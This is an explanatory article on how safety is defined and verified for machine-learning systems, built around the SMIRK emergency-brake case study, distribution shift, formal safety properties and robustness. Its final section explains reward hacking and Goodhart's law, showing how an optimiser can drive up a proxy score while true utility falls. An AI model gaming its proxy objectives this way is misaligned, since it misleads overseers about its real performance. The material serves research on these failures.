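# Defining and verifying the safety of machine-learning systems: specification, proof and distribution shift

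## What safety means in engineering, and what a learned component changes

Safety engineering deals with systems whose failure can injure people or damage property and the environment, such as aircraft, cars, nuclear reactors, ventilators and railway signals. Its methods work best where engineers can write down what a system must do, check that it does so, and state the conditions in which people will use it. Commercial jets are the usual example of its success. At the 2022 accident rate, someone boarding a jet every day would fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident, according to figures in the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025).

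Engineers now also build such systems with learned components, in which an algorithm fits the behaviour to data instead of a programmer writing it out. Computer vision is the standard example. Nobody knows how to write rules that pick out a pedestrian from a grid of pixels, but a neural network trained on enough labelled images does it fairly well. However, much of what safety engineers do with software depends on somebody having written the rules.

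### The basic vocabulary

Many standards take their terms from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for the committees that draft them. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. For a machine under software control, it is most convenient to treat a hazard as a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a car closing on a pedestrian without braking. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and the probability depends partly on whether anyone can avoid the harm once a hazard arises.

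Safety is then "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", where tolerable risk is the level that a society accepts in a given context. So a safe product still carries some risk, and the line moves. The National Academies committee points out that the Wright brothers accepted far more risk than anyone accepts in flying today. ISO/IEC distrust the word "safe" enough to recommend "protective helmet" over "safety helmet", in case buyers take the label as a promise. (Rival definitions of safety exist, and some of them suit learned systems better.)

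A specification is a statement of what a system must and must not do, precise enough that someone can recognise a violation. Verification checks that the system meets its specification. Validation checks that a system meeting its specification also serves its intended purpose.

Machine-learning practitioners use "validation" differently, to mean the repeated scoring of a model during training, by the team training it, to tune the training algorithm (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019, *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*). "We validated the model" can therefore mean either that an independent assessor found it fit for its users or only that the developers monitored its scores during training.

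### An emergency brake, and how engineers assure it

An automatic emergency brake senses an obstacle ahead and slows or stops the car when a collision is close. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a pledge to fit one to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States.

Complete, public safety arguments for such brakes are scarce, so Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, built a brake of their own and published everything about it. That includes its safety case, meaning a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. SMIRK exists only in a driving simulator, and its makers insist that nobody should ever put it in a real vehicle. It works like this:

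- Radar picks up an object, and ordinary code calculates the time to collision.
- If that time is under four seconds, the latest camera image goes to a neural network, the pedestrian detector, which draws a box around anything it classifies as a pedestrian.
- If there is a box, a second network compresses the image and reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction marks the image as unlike the training data, and SMIRK then rejects it.
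- Some hand-written rules discard absurdities (pedestrians do not fly), and whatever survives triggers full braking.

The usual assurance process starts with hazard analysis. In a workshop, the SMIRK team identified two hazards: a missed pedestrian, and "ghost braking", where the car brakes hard for a traffic cone or an animal. Risk assessment comes next. A missed pedestrian is the more severe hazard, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver can do nothing about it.

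The team derived this safety requirement from the hazards: SMIRK shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. They turned the "if" half into a requirement that the detector identify pedestrians, and the "only if" half into a requirement to reject input that does not resemble the training data. They then set numerical targets for the detector, which must identify pedestrians with 93% accuracy within 80 metres, miss no more than 7% within 50 metres, and raise at most one false alarm per thousand images.

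Design, verification and validation come after that, followed by monitoring for as long as the system is in use. Whenever the remaining risk is not tolerable, the engineers reduce it and assess it again. They preferably design the hazard out, failing that they add guards, and they rely on warning the user only as a last resort.

ISO/IEC also caution that a measure against one risk can create another, as happened with SMIRK's second network. On images the developers had never used, it cut false alarms within 80 metres from 330 to 23. It also rejected many real pedestrians, which raised misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927, or from 0.18% of the images to 3.2%. Both numbers stay within the limits. But the trade-off is worse than it looks, because about half of the 330 false alarms were children around whom the detector had drawn a badly fitting box, and braking for them would have been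 correct.

The system tests show the difference between verification and validation. In 25 simulated encounters with a pedestrian, SMIRK braked at the first possible moment every time but still hit the pedestrian twice. In one collision, a pedestrian 20 metres away was running towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. The braking met the requirement, but verifying that can't show whether a four-second trigger and a camera are enough to protect people, which is a question for validation.

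### From requirement to line of code

In conventional safety-critical software, engineers document the links between hazards and the program. NASA's *SWE-052*, a rule for the agency's own projects, requires managers to record two-way links between hazards and software requirements, between requirements and design components, between design components and code, and between requirements and the tests that verify them.

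The radar half of SMIRK, which is ordinary software, is an example. The hazard is a missed pedestrian. The requirement is to raise an alert when the time to collision falls below four seconds. The design assigns this to one module, where a line of code might divide distance by closing speed and compare the result with 4. A test places an object 30 metres ahead, closing at 10 metres per second, and checks that the system raises an alert.

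An engineer who follows the trail forwards, from requirements to code, finds requirements that nobody implemented. Following it backwards reveals "orphans", pieces of code with no parent requirement, and the team must then decide whether each one is necessary. The backward check is arguably more valuable for safety because it finds behaviour that nobody asked for. According to Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, aviation's software standard also calls for tests of all the conditions that contribute to a decision in the code.

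### What training does instead

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. SMIRK's detector has about 7.5 million, in 191 layers. Training chooses them. The algorithm runs the network on some example images and computes a loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs depart from the correct labels. It then nudges every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. For SMIRK it did this eight images at a time, ten times through the whole training set. Written out, the aim is to find

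$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its correct label, $f_\theta$ the network with parameters $\theta$, $\ell$ the loss on one example and $n$ the number of examples. In practice the algorithm settles for parameters that make the average low, and hardly ever reaches zero. Tambon and colleagues describe the change as one from deduction to induction: programmers used to write the rules that govern behaviour, and now an algorithm infers them from samples.

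The formula contains an average but no hazard or severity, and an average can be excellent even when the system does badly on some rare kind of case. Without its second network, SMIRK's detector missed 165 pedestrians in roughly 87,000 images taken within 50 metres, about one in 500. Among the 1,031 images in which the pedestrian was touching the edge of the frame, it also missed 165, about one in six. Partly visible pedestrians are harder to recognise, so the averaging is surely not the only cause, but a developer who looked only at the average would not have discovered the problem. Engineers can give dangerous cases more weight in the loss, and the National Academies committee recommends setting separate accuracy targets for separate scenarios, but both methods require someone to identify the scenarios first.

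### Where the trail breaks

The missed-pedestrian hazard can be traced to a system requirement, and from there to a detector requirement, as before. The next step should trace the detector requirement to design and code, but this is no longer possible. The detector's code is a general-purpose package, downloaded and left unmodified, and the same code would detect traffic cones if it had been trained on them. Its 7.5 million parameters make it a pedestrian detector, and every one of them is an orphan in NASA's sense, because no requirement explains its value.

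The SMIRK team traced the requirements to the data, using a matrix that relates twelve requirements on the detector to a list of requirements on the images. For example, the images must show pedestrians from 10 to 100 metres away and at every angle from which the camera could capture someone upright. The boxes that mark the correct answers may be at most 10% too large. This link between requirements and data is general. Ashmore and colleagues write that the data "encode the requirements", and the National Academies committee goes further, treating the data as the component's specification, one that "will always be incomplete".

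SMIRK's camera produces images of 752 by 480 pixels. Even in black and white, with 256 shades of grey, the number of possible images has about 869,000 digits, while the training set holds roughly 110,000 images. Nearly all of the possible images are meaningless static, but the meaningful ones still outnumber any data set anyone could collect. Engineers must therefore assume that the network interpolates sensibly, so that an input between two training examples gets an answer between theirs. That assumption can fail. The National Academies committee reprints a well-known example in which a change too small for the eye to notice makes a network classify a school bus as an ostrich.

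SMIRK's data are also incomplete in more ordinary ways. The simulator offers eight human figures; all the children are boys and all the road workers are men. Only three of the eight appear in the training data, and none of the three is a child. The complete system still found 99.4% of the children within 80 metres, so incomplete data need not produce a bad detector. But the developers have no explanation they can inspect to judge whether the system would detect a ninth figure, such as a woman under a large umbrella, as well as it detected the boys.

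In the published safety case, the written requirement allows at most 1% of five-image sequences to contain more than one miss, but the results table uses a limit of 3%. The complete system scored 2.3% on the independent test images, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. Any careful reader can catch this slip because both limits are written down and linked, but nobody can catch a wrong learned parameter this way.

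The National Academies committee compares a 5% error rate, which counts as excellent on a standard image-recognition benchmark, with the failure rates below one in a billion that engineers expect of critical subsystems. The comparison is loose, because such targets usually measure failures per hour of operation and the benchmark measures wrong answers per image. But the gap is too large to be explained by the difference in units, and the committee concludes that statistical learning alone essentially cannot close it. The rest of the system therefore has to tolerate a detector that is sometimes wrong.

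### Operational design domain and distribution shift

Every number so far holds for particular conditions. Engineers call the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work its operational design domain. SMIRK's domain is deliberately tiny: a single-lane asphalt road through open green fields, clear daylight with the sun overhead, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

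Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which engineers trained and tested a system and the data it meets in use. It can occur even when the system stays within its domain, because the domain defines only which conditions are permitted, while the distribution also includes how often each one occurs. Suppose SMIRK's car takes a new route past a village school. The road, the weather and the speed all stay within the domain, but children now make up most of the pedestrians, so the average error rate measured on the old mix of pedestrians no longer predicts the error rate on this route. The National Academies committee describes the same problem in medicine, where a hospital serving veterans or rural patients adopts an imaging system trained at a university hospital.

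If the car drives on until dusk, it leaves the domain and the data shift as well. If someone ignored the warning and moved SMIRK from the simulator to a real car, practically every image would immediately differ from the training data, even on a sunny day.

Brakes on real cars must also work outside such easy conditions. *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a November 2026 press release from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, reports that in preliminary tests on model-year 2025 cars, current systems had difficulty avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The regulator has proposed giving major carmakers until September 2031, instead of 2029, to meet a stricter standard, and it is asking for data on false braking, SMIRK's second hazard. The tests covered whole vehicles, so poor sensors or physical limits may be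 as responsible for the results as learned components.

The car can, to some extent, check whether it is inside its domain and hand over to the driver if it is not. But recognising fog or failing light requires cameras and often another learned component, which makes errors of its own. Engineers can test that component only on the conditions outside the domain that they thought to collect. The National Academies committee concludes that nobody can check before deployment whether those examples cover the ways in which the world will differ.

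Several kinds of evidence can help show whether a brake like this is safe, but they differ in the strongest claim they can support. Operating records, accident investigations and laboratory experiments can support "we observed no failure" over a given number of miles or trials, and a single failure refutes a claim of perfection. Statistical tests can support "it rarely fails" and quantify how rarely, as long as the test inputs resemble those in use. Theorems and machine-checked proofs can support "it cannot fail", but only for the property specified and the mathematical model used in the proof. Conceptual analysis defines what counts as a failure, and expert argument combines the evidence into a safety case for a particular use, but neither can establish any of the three claims alone.

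## Definitions of safety for learned systems, compared

Two engineers can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is safe, because they define safety differently. Five definitions matter for learned systems, and they concern how much harm the system does, how much people know about it, which behaviours it can produce, where people use it, and who looks after it once it is in use.

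### Tolerable risk

ISO/IEC defines safety as freedom from risk which is not tolerable, and many other definitions are similar. ISO 26262, a safety standard for the electronics in road vehicles, uses "unreasonable" instead of "not tolerable", and the industrial standard IEC 61508 uses "unacceptable", according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025). *On the Meaning of AI Safety* similarly defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI.

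A usable definition of safety has to allow some risk, because a car that posed none could never be driven. Setting a tolerable level of risk also lets a regulator compare a brake and a human driver on the same scale.

The standards are vague about who sets the required level of safety. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that under UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, the people who write the safety case also decide what "safe" means in it.

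Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a legal scholar, would call a system acceptably safe when it meets a set of constraints. One of these will usually be a limit on total risk, while others might limit the harm to a particular group or forbid breaking traffic law. Their deeper objection to relying on total risk alone is that a system can reduce it while behaving in ways that many people would still consider unsafe. For example, automation might halve road deaths but double pedestrian deaths, or a car might prevent rear-end collisions by rolling through stop signs whenever it judged the junction clear.

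The older definition arguably covers this already. ISO/IEC tell engineers to identify everyone a product affects, including vulnerable people, and to estimate the risk to the affected group. Carmakers also tend to examine hazards one at a time instead of adding them up. Koopman and Widen observe, however, that a company that wants cheap compliance will read a loose definition in whichever way costs it least. That is a good reason to write the constraints down, but not much of a reason to abandon tolerable risk, which their proposal keeps as one constraint among several.

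There is also a dispute about which harms should count as risks. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025) describes growing pressure to include systemic harms from AI as well as physical ones.

ISO/IEC qualify their definition by saying that "safe" means protected from *recognised* hazards. This is the most awkward part of the definition for learned components, because they can fail in ways that nobody has recognised, and a risk estimate leaves those failures out.

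### Less risk and less ignorance

In *Safe Design*, the philosopher Hansson (2006) imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. According to the risk analysis, sinking is so unlikely that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis might be wrong.

Decision theorists distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known (as at a roulette table), from uncertainty, where they are not. Engineers guard against both. They build a bridge to carry twice its maximum load partly because loads and materials vary, which they can often express as a probability, and partly because their theory of how bridges fail might be wrong or the design might contain a mistake. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the safety literature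 and argued that the distinction between risk and uncertainty helps make sense of them.

Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, brought the idea to learned systems. They define safety as minimising both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harms, where epistemic uncertainty is the kind that comes from lack of knowledge and that more information could reduce. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its cost passes some threshold, so a bad film recommendation normally doesn't count. Risk is the expected loss:

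$$R(\theta) = \iint p(x,y)\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big)\; dx\, dy$$

Here $p$ is the probability density with which inputs $x$ and correct answers $y$ turn up in use, and $f_\theta$ and $\ell$ are the network and the loss, as in the training formula. Nobody knows $p$, so training minimises the average loss over a sample of examples instead. That average can be very low in a dangerous system, for several reasons:

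- The loss usually takes no account of how badly a wrong answer injures someone.
- The data may shift, and the developers may have no way of finding out what the right distribution is.
- Even a sample from the right distribution can miss improbable regions entirely. What the network does there depends on the assumptions built into that type of network, and not on evidence.
- The mathematics that connects the average to the expected loss concerns large numbers of cases. A system that makes only a few predictions can do much worse than its expected loss, and the person in front of the car meets it once.

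Suppose one in a million images shows a particular kind of scene. A training set of 110,000 images, about the size of SMIRK's, has roughly a 90% chance of containing no such scene, and the training loss would then carry no information about it. A fleet of cars that processes a billion images will encounter the scene about a thousand times.

Some decision theorists think the distinction is unnecessary, because a rational person can put a probability on anything. On their view, the analyst of the unsinkable ship forgot to include the chance of having made a mistake, and including it may well make the lifeboats worth the money. Hansson replies that it is hard to see how a calculation could accurately account for its own possible errors. That seems a fair description of engineering practice, whether or not it holds for an ideally rational person.

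A more practical difficulty is that the definition requires two things at once but gives no way to trade one off against the other. SMIRK's second network, which rejects unfamiliar images, is a measure against uncertainty, but it made the system miss many more real pedestrians. The definition doesn't settle whether this made the system safer. "Minimise" also doesn't set a point at which a system is safe enough to sell. The definition is therefore much more useful as advice to a designer than as a test of a finished product.

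### A property that holds in every execution

In program verification, "safety" has a narrower meaning that involves neither probability nor injury. The standard definitions come from *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985), which treats an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states (if the program stops, its last state repeats forever). A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if all its possible executions belong to the set.

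Informally, a safety property is a requirement that some bad thing never happens. Write $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states of an execution $\sigma$. Then $P$ is a safety property if, for every execution $\sigma$,

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\, \forall \beta : \; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

In words, any execution that violates the property does so at some identifiable point, and no continuation $\beta$ can put it right afterwards. A liveness property is a requirement that some good thing eventually happens. For every finite sequence of states $\alpha$,

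$$\exists \beta : \; \alpha\beta \in P$$

so whatever has happened up to now, there is still a way for things to turn out well.

"The car never touches a pedestrian" is a safety property. "After every alert, the car eventually brakes" is a liveness property. It is fairly useless, because a car that still has not braked an hour after an alert hasn't yet violated it. Adding a deadline, as in "After every alert, the car brakes within half a second", makes it a safety property, because half a second of recording is enough to refute it.

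Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given any property $P$, let $\bar P$ be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let $L$ be the set of all executions except those that are in $\bar P$ but not in $P$. The intersection of $\bar P$ and $L$ is exactly $P$, so it remains to show that $L$ is a liveness property. If it weren't, there would be some finite sequence whose every continuation lay in $\bar P$ but outside $P$. Deleting all those continuations from $\bar P$ would leave a smaller safety property that still contained $P$, which contradicts the choice of $\bar P$.

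This sense of "safe" has one great attraction for anyone worried about rare failures. It covers every execution, so a good average can't hide a bad case. (Whether an algorithm can decide if a given network has such a property is a separate question.)

Somebody has to choose the bad thing, and the definition puts almost no restriction on the choice. In one of the paper's examples, first-come-first-served, the bad thing is serving a later request before an earlier one. So a program can have any number of proven safety properties and still kill people. A system can also satisfy a safety property by doing nothing, as a parked car satisfies the property of never running anyone over. For a learned component, the property that matters also usually contains a word like "pedestrian", which nobody can define in terms of pixels.

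The usual workaround is to prove that the system satisfies a property people *can* define, such as a speed limit or a minimum distance from anything the radar detects, and to argue separately that this property prevents the harm. This is sensible, but it moves much of the difficulty into the separate argument, which isn't a proof.

### A whole system in its setting

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot that poses different risks in a care home and in a factory. In the care home, the robot works close to frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In the factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. Assessing the robot alone would miss these differences. *Taxonomy of Machine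 Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) reserves the word "safety" for whole systems and uses "dependability" for a learned component's low rate of errors in its intended conditions.

In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor make the same case about large language models, focusing mainly on deliberate misuse. Their best example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures someone to a malicious web page. The email itself is ordinary, perhaps a note about an urgent deadline, and only the linked page is malicious. The model that writes the email has no access to that page, so the only way to guarantee that it never writes a phishing email is to have it refuse to write emails at all.

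*Engineering a Safer World* (2011), by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, takes a still broader view of safety. The machine-learning researcher Dietterich (2025) summarises it in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* as treating safety as a control problem, where the controller includes the organisations that build and run the system, the regulators and even elected officials. They must correct for disturbances such as budget cuts and staff reductions, as well as new road conditions.

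*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that changing the model is sometimes the sensible way to prevent a harm, and that blanket statements either way don't help. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are bad whatever anyone does with them, and that their argument is weaker for accidents than for misuse. Risk can also depend on the setting even when the model is the best place to reduce it.

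The phishing argument also depends on the model doing only a small part of the job. An AI agent that scans a victim's social media profiles, writes the email, takes over the account and copies out the data has most of the context, and a refusal at that point would not block anyone's marketing campaign.

A harder problem for this definition is that some components have no particular setting. McDermid and colleagues describe an electric motor that a carmaker might fit to every wheel, to the back axle alone, or in some other arrangement. Analysing all the possible uses was harder than analysing one actual design. A general-purpose language model has far more possible uses than a motor, so its developer may have no way to finish the assessment, even if safety does depend on the setting.

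### Control and redesign that never finish

Dietterich accepts the traditional process of hazard analysis, requirements and testing for known hazards. But cars and aircraft operate in an open world where new hazards keep appearing. Pressure to cut cost and weight makes this worse by pushing designs towards the limit of what the known hazards allow, and an unknown hazard may lie just beyond that limit. Dietterich concludes that "design is never finished", and considers a system safe if the people responsible for it watch for trouble, correct for it, and stay ready to resume the design process at any time.

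Anomalies and near misses can be measured before anyone gets hurt, but near misses can be hard to recognise. In one of Dietterich's examples, a car must stay two metres away from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees it coming and jumps clear, so the car's log shows that it stayed at least two metres away. To count this as a near miss, the system has to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still.

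On its own, a definition of safety as continual redesign could let a company release a bad product, fix it after each accident, and call it safe. Dietterich's scheme avoids this by also requiring the system to meet a risk limit before release. The example limit for a truck on a motorway is one death in 100 million hours, and monitoring is required in addition. Continual redesign therefore makes most sense as an addition to tolerable risk, covering the period after release.

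It also relies on noticing the disturbance. Dietterich reports an experiment in which a network learned six categories of image and then received images from four others. Many of the new images fell among the clusters of familiar ones in the network's internal features, so a detector that uses those features can't pick them out. Detection methods have improved since, but none is guaranteed to catch everything new.

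### When nobody has said what failure is

One argument would rule out calling many AI models "safe" before any of these definitions applied, because the models have no stated standard to meet. A climbing rope's rating specifies the load it must hold, the age beyond which people must not use it and the jobs it must not be used for, so a rope can fail a test against its rating. Language models often have nothing comparable. If nobody has stated what a model must do, what it must not do and where people may use it, no result counts as a failure and the buyer learns nothing from a pass. On this argument, people should treat such a model as unsafe, rather than "partly safe" or "safe enough for consumers", until someone writes the standard.

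A system may be safe even if no one has defined what safety means for it, but users then have no justification for trusting it. Testers who attack a model to look for dangerous behaviour do useful work, since they can show that it is dangerous in some respect. They can't show that it is safe unless someone has first said what that would involve.

### Two brakes

Suppose a city must choose between two driverless cars that differ only in their brakes. Cars with Brake A seriously injure 2 people per 100 million miles, and human drivers injure 4. In both cases, the injuries fall evenly on everyone. Cars with Brake B injure 1, but Brake B never stops for wheelchair users, who are 1% of the people these cars meet and suffer half of the injuries it causes.

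| Serious injuries per 100 million miles | Human drivers | Brake A | Brake B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Everyone else | 3.96 | 1.98 | 0.5 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The definitions give these verdicts:

| Meaning of "safe" | Brake A | Brake B |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk no higher than with human drivers | Safe | Safe, and the better of the two |
| Risk to each group no higher than with human drivers | Safe | Not safe |
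| Least risk and least epistemic uncertainty | No verdict | No verdict, though its risk is lower |
| The car never hits anyone it could have stopped for | Not safe, if even one injury was avoidable | Not safe |
| Safe as part of a whole system in its setting | Depends on the setting | Perhaps safe on a motorway, not outside a hospital |
| Safe under continuing control and redesign | Safe if someone is watching and able to respond | Not safe until someone repairs it |

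No limit on total risk can allow Brake A and rule out Brake B, so anyone who finds only Brake B unacceptable must care about something besides the total. Koopman and Widen's constraints are one way to specify what that is. Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest another, which is to cap the risk to members of a protected group at, for instance, 5/4 of the risk to everyone else. However, their formula compares each group's total loss without dividing by the size of the group, so Brake B passes easily, at 0.5 against 0.5. If we divide by group size, as their explanation seems to intend, a wheelchair user's risk is 99 times anyone else's and Brake B fails.

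Epistemic uncertainty counts against both brakes. In one sense, there is less uncertainty about Brake B's known fault than about Brake A's unexplained injuries. But a development team that overlooked wheelchairs may have overlooked prams and crutches too.

Choosing Brake A over Brake B would prevent 0.48 injuries to wheelchair users per 100 million miles but add 1.48 among everyone else, or about three extra injuries for each one avoided. Some people will think that choice is plainly wrong, and others will think that no city may run cars that are twelve times as dangerous to wheelchair users as human drivers are. The city may face this choice only temporarily, because Brake B's injuries follow a pattern that shows its developers which images to collect and what to retrain. Brake A's developers have no comparable pattern to guide a repair. If Brake B's repair worked and did no damage elsewhere,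 it would injure about 0.5 people per 100 million miles, a quarter of Brake A's rate, and the objection to it would no longer apply.

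## Why learned behaviour is hard to specify

Developers mostly use machine learning for tasks whose rules nobody can write down, so they have no rules to check the trained system against. Rueß and Burton (2022) observe in *Safe AI* that learning is particularly successful in applications such as translation, where concise specifications are difficult or impossible to obtain. Verification still needs a specification, so developers check learned components against incomplete substitutes.

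### The distance rule and the pedestrian

A whole system is often easier to specify than its learned parts. Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, gives this requirement for an automatic emergency brake:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\mathrm{dist}(\text{car},\, \text{object}) > \Delta\big)$$

The notation is temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. $\mathbf{G}$ means "now and at every later moment", so the car must always stay more than a distance $\Delta$ from the object. This is a safety property in the formal sense. It needs refining, because a pedestrian who walks up to a parked car would violate it. But engineers can argue about it, test it in simulation and check it by measuring the distance.

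A pedestrian detector must report a pedestrian if and only if there is one in the image. To check that it does so for every image, someone would have to define, in terms of pixel values, which images contain a pedestrian. A program that computed this definition would be a perfect detector, so nobody would need to train one. Wayne (2026) similarly argues in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that you can't prove your app recognises birds if you can't formalise the human notion of a bird.

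Designers can easily tell a person to pick out traffic lights, because the person already knows what one looks like, but a checker would need a definition it could apply to pixels. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers, overlooks this difference when it treats the task as one that designers can describe precisely without much trouble. Even people disagree about edge cases, such as whether a man on a scooter or a life-size photograph of a woman on the side of a bus counts as a pedestrian.

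SMIRK's developers set limits on error rates instead. These limits are useful, but somebody still has to label the images, and a single drive can't show that the system exceeds them. Wayne points out that TLA+, a language for describing and checking designs, can't directly express statistical properties, because its properties must hold or fail in each execution separately.

Seshia therefore recommends starting with the requirement on the whole system and working back to the component. Rueß and Burton write the derived requirement roughly like this:

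$$x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{perception}(x) \in \mathrm{wp}(\mathrm{controller})(S)$$

If $S$ is the set of safe situations, the weakest precondition $\mathrm{wp}(\mathrm{controller})(S)$ is the set of all perception outputs from which the controller will keep the car in $S$. Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second and can brake at 7.5 metres per second squared. It needs 15 metres to stop, so to stay more than 2 metres from someone standing in the road, it must start braking more than 17 metres away. Ignoring delays, the detector could miss that person in every image from 80 metres down to 18, and the car could still stop in time. Mislabelling the person as a lamp post would also be safe, provided the controller brakes for lamp posts.

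The derived requirement distinguishes hazardous errors from harmless ones. Seshia shows one misclassification of each kind by an image network in a simulated braking system. However, the requirement still contains the word "person". Engineers could remove it by making the car brake for anything its sensors detect, but that would bring back ghost braking.

### Examples in place of rules

The data can serve as the specification. Teams usually collect one dataset and split it into training and test data, so the test measures only how well the network does on more of the same kind of data. In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019) suggest that the customer and the developer instead agree on the test data at the start, as a requirements specification, and treat the training data as the design. Their example requires 40% fine days, 30% fine nights,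 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights, with separate limits for each condition on how often the network may confuse pedestrians with vehicles.

This is an improvement, since a reviewer can look at such a table and object that it has no snow. But the examples are still incomplete, and adding conditions helps less than one might hope because each new condition multiplies the number of combinations. Rueß and Burton note that $n$ yes-or-no features of a scene give $2^n$ combinations, so thirty features (rain, glare, an umbrella, a pushchair and so on) give more than a billion. A set of examples also can't state that the system must never do something, however many scenes it includes.

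### Local robustness

A partial specification constrains some of the behaviour and leaves the rest open. The best-known one for neural networks is local robustness, the property that a network's answer stays the same for every input within a given distance of a given input. For a network $f$, an input $x_0$ and a distance $\varepsilon$:

$$\forall x: \; d(x, x_0) \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(x_0)$$

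The function $d$ measures how different two inputs are, often by the largest change to any one pixel. If $x_0$ is a picture of a pedestrian and $\varepsilon$ is two shades of grey out of 256, the network must give the same answer after any change that lightens or darkens each pixel by up to two shades. This requirement would rule out failures like the school bus classified as an ostrich, and tools can prove that some networks meet it. It also doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian, because it compares the network's answers only with each other.

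For the same reason, a network that labels the pedestrian a traffic cone in this image and every nearby one counts as perfectly robust under the formula. Seshia also notes that the small changes may never occur on a road, and that an error may have no effect on the car. Large changes to the pixels can also leave the meaning of an image unchanged. If the pedestrian takes one step to the left, many pixels change by far more than two shades, and the formula doesn't cover this case.

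Requiring robustness around every possible image would make a network useless, because a chain of tiny steps connects any image to any other. If no step may change the answer, the network must give the same answer for a crowded crossing and an empty road. A useful network therefore has to stop being robust somewhere, ideally at the boundary between images with a pedestrian and images without one. Nobody has been able to locate that boundary, which is why the behaviour was hard to specify to begin with.

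Seshia's alternative, semantic robustness, varies the scene instead of the pixels. An engineer slightly changes a pedestrian's position or the lighting, renders the original and changed scenes, and requires the model to give similar outputs for both. This covers changes such as the pedestrian stepping to the left, but only as well as the renderer imitates the world.

### Scores in place of goals

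Training adjusts a model to improve a numerical score. When developers can't measure what they want, they use a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for it. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), developers of language models build this proxy from human ratings, ratings by other AI models, or programs that check answers.

Goodhart's law is the usual warning about proxies: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists four variants distinguished by Manheim and Garrabrant. Suppose a regulator ranks emergency brakes by their scores on a test track:

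- **Regressional:** the brake with the top score was probably also lucky, so it is likely to be worse than its score suggests.
- **Extremal:** scores track safety among ordinary brakes, but the brake with a perfect score may be so sensitive that it stops for shadows.
- **Causal:** careful companies make safe brakes and also score well, so fitting better tyres for the test raises the score without improving the brake.
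- **Adversarial:** a manufacturer finds out where the dummies stand and tunes the brake to those positions.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when an incomplete proxy objective becomes ruinous. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources, but gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. In their example, the designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers leave diversity and well-being out of the objective because both are hard to measure.

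Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and nothing can fall below zero. The algorithm then gradually trades the omitted attributes for the others:

| | Start | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and engagement (each) | 1 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Diversity and well-being (each) | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Proxy objective | 2 | 10 | 14.1 |
| True utility | 16 | 20 | 14.1 |

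The proxy rises throughout, while true utility rises at first but ends below where it started. A team that checked only the early results would conclude that the proxy worked.

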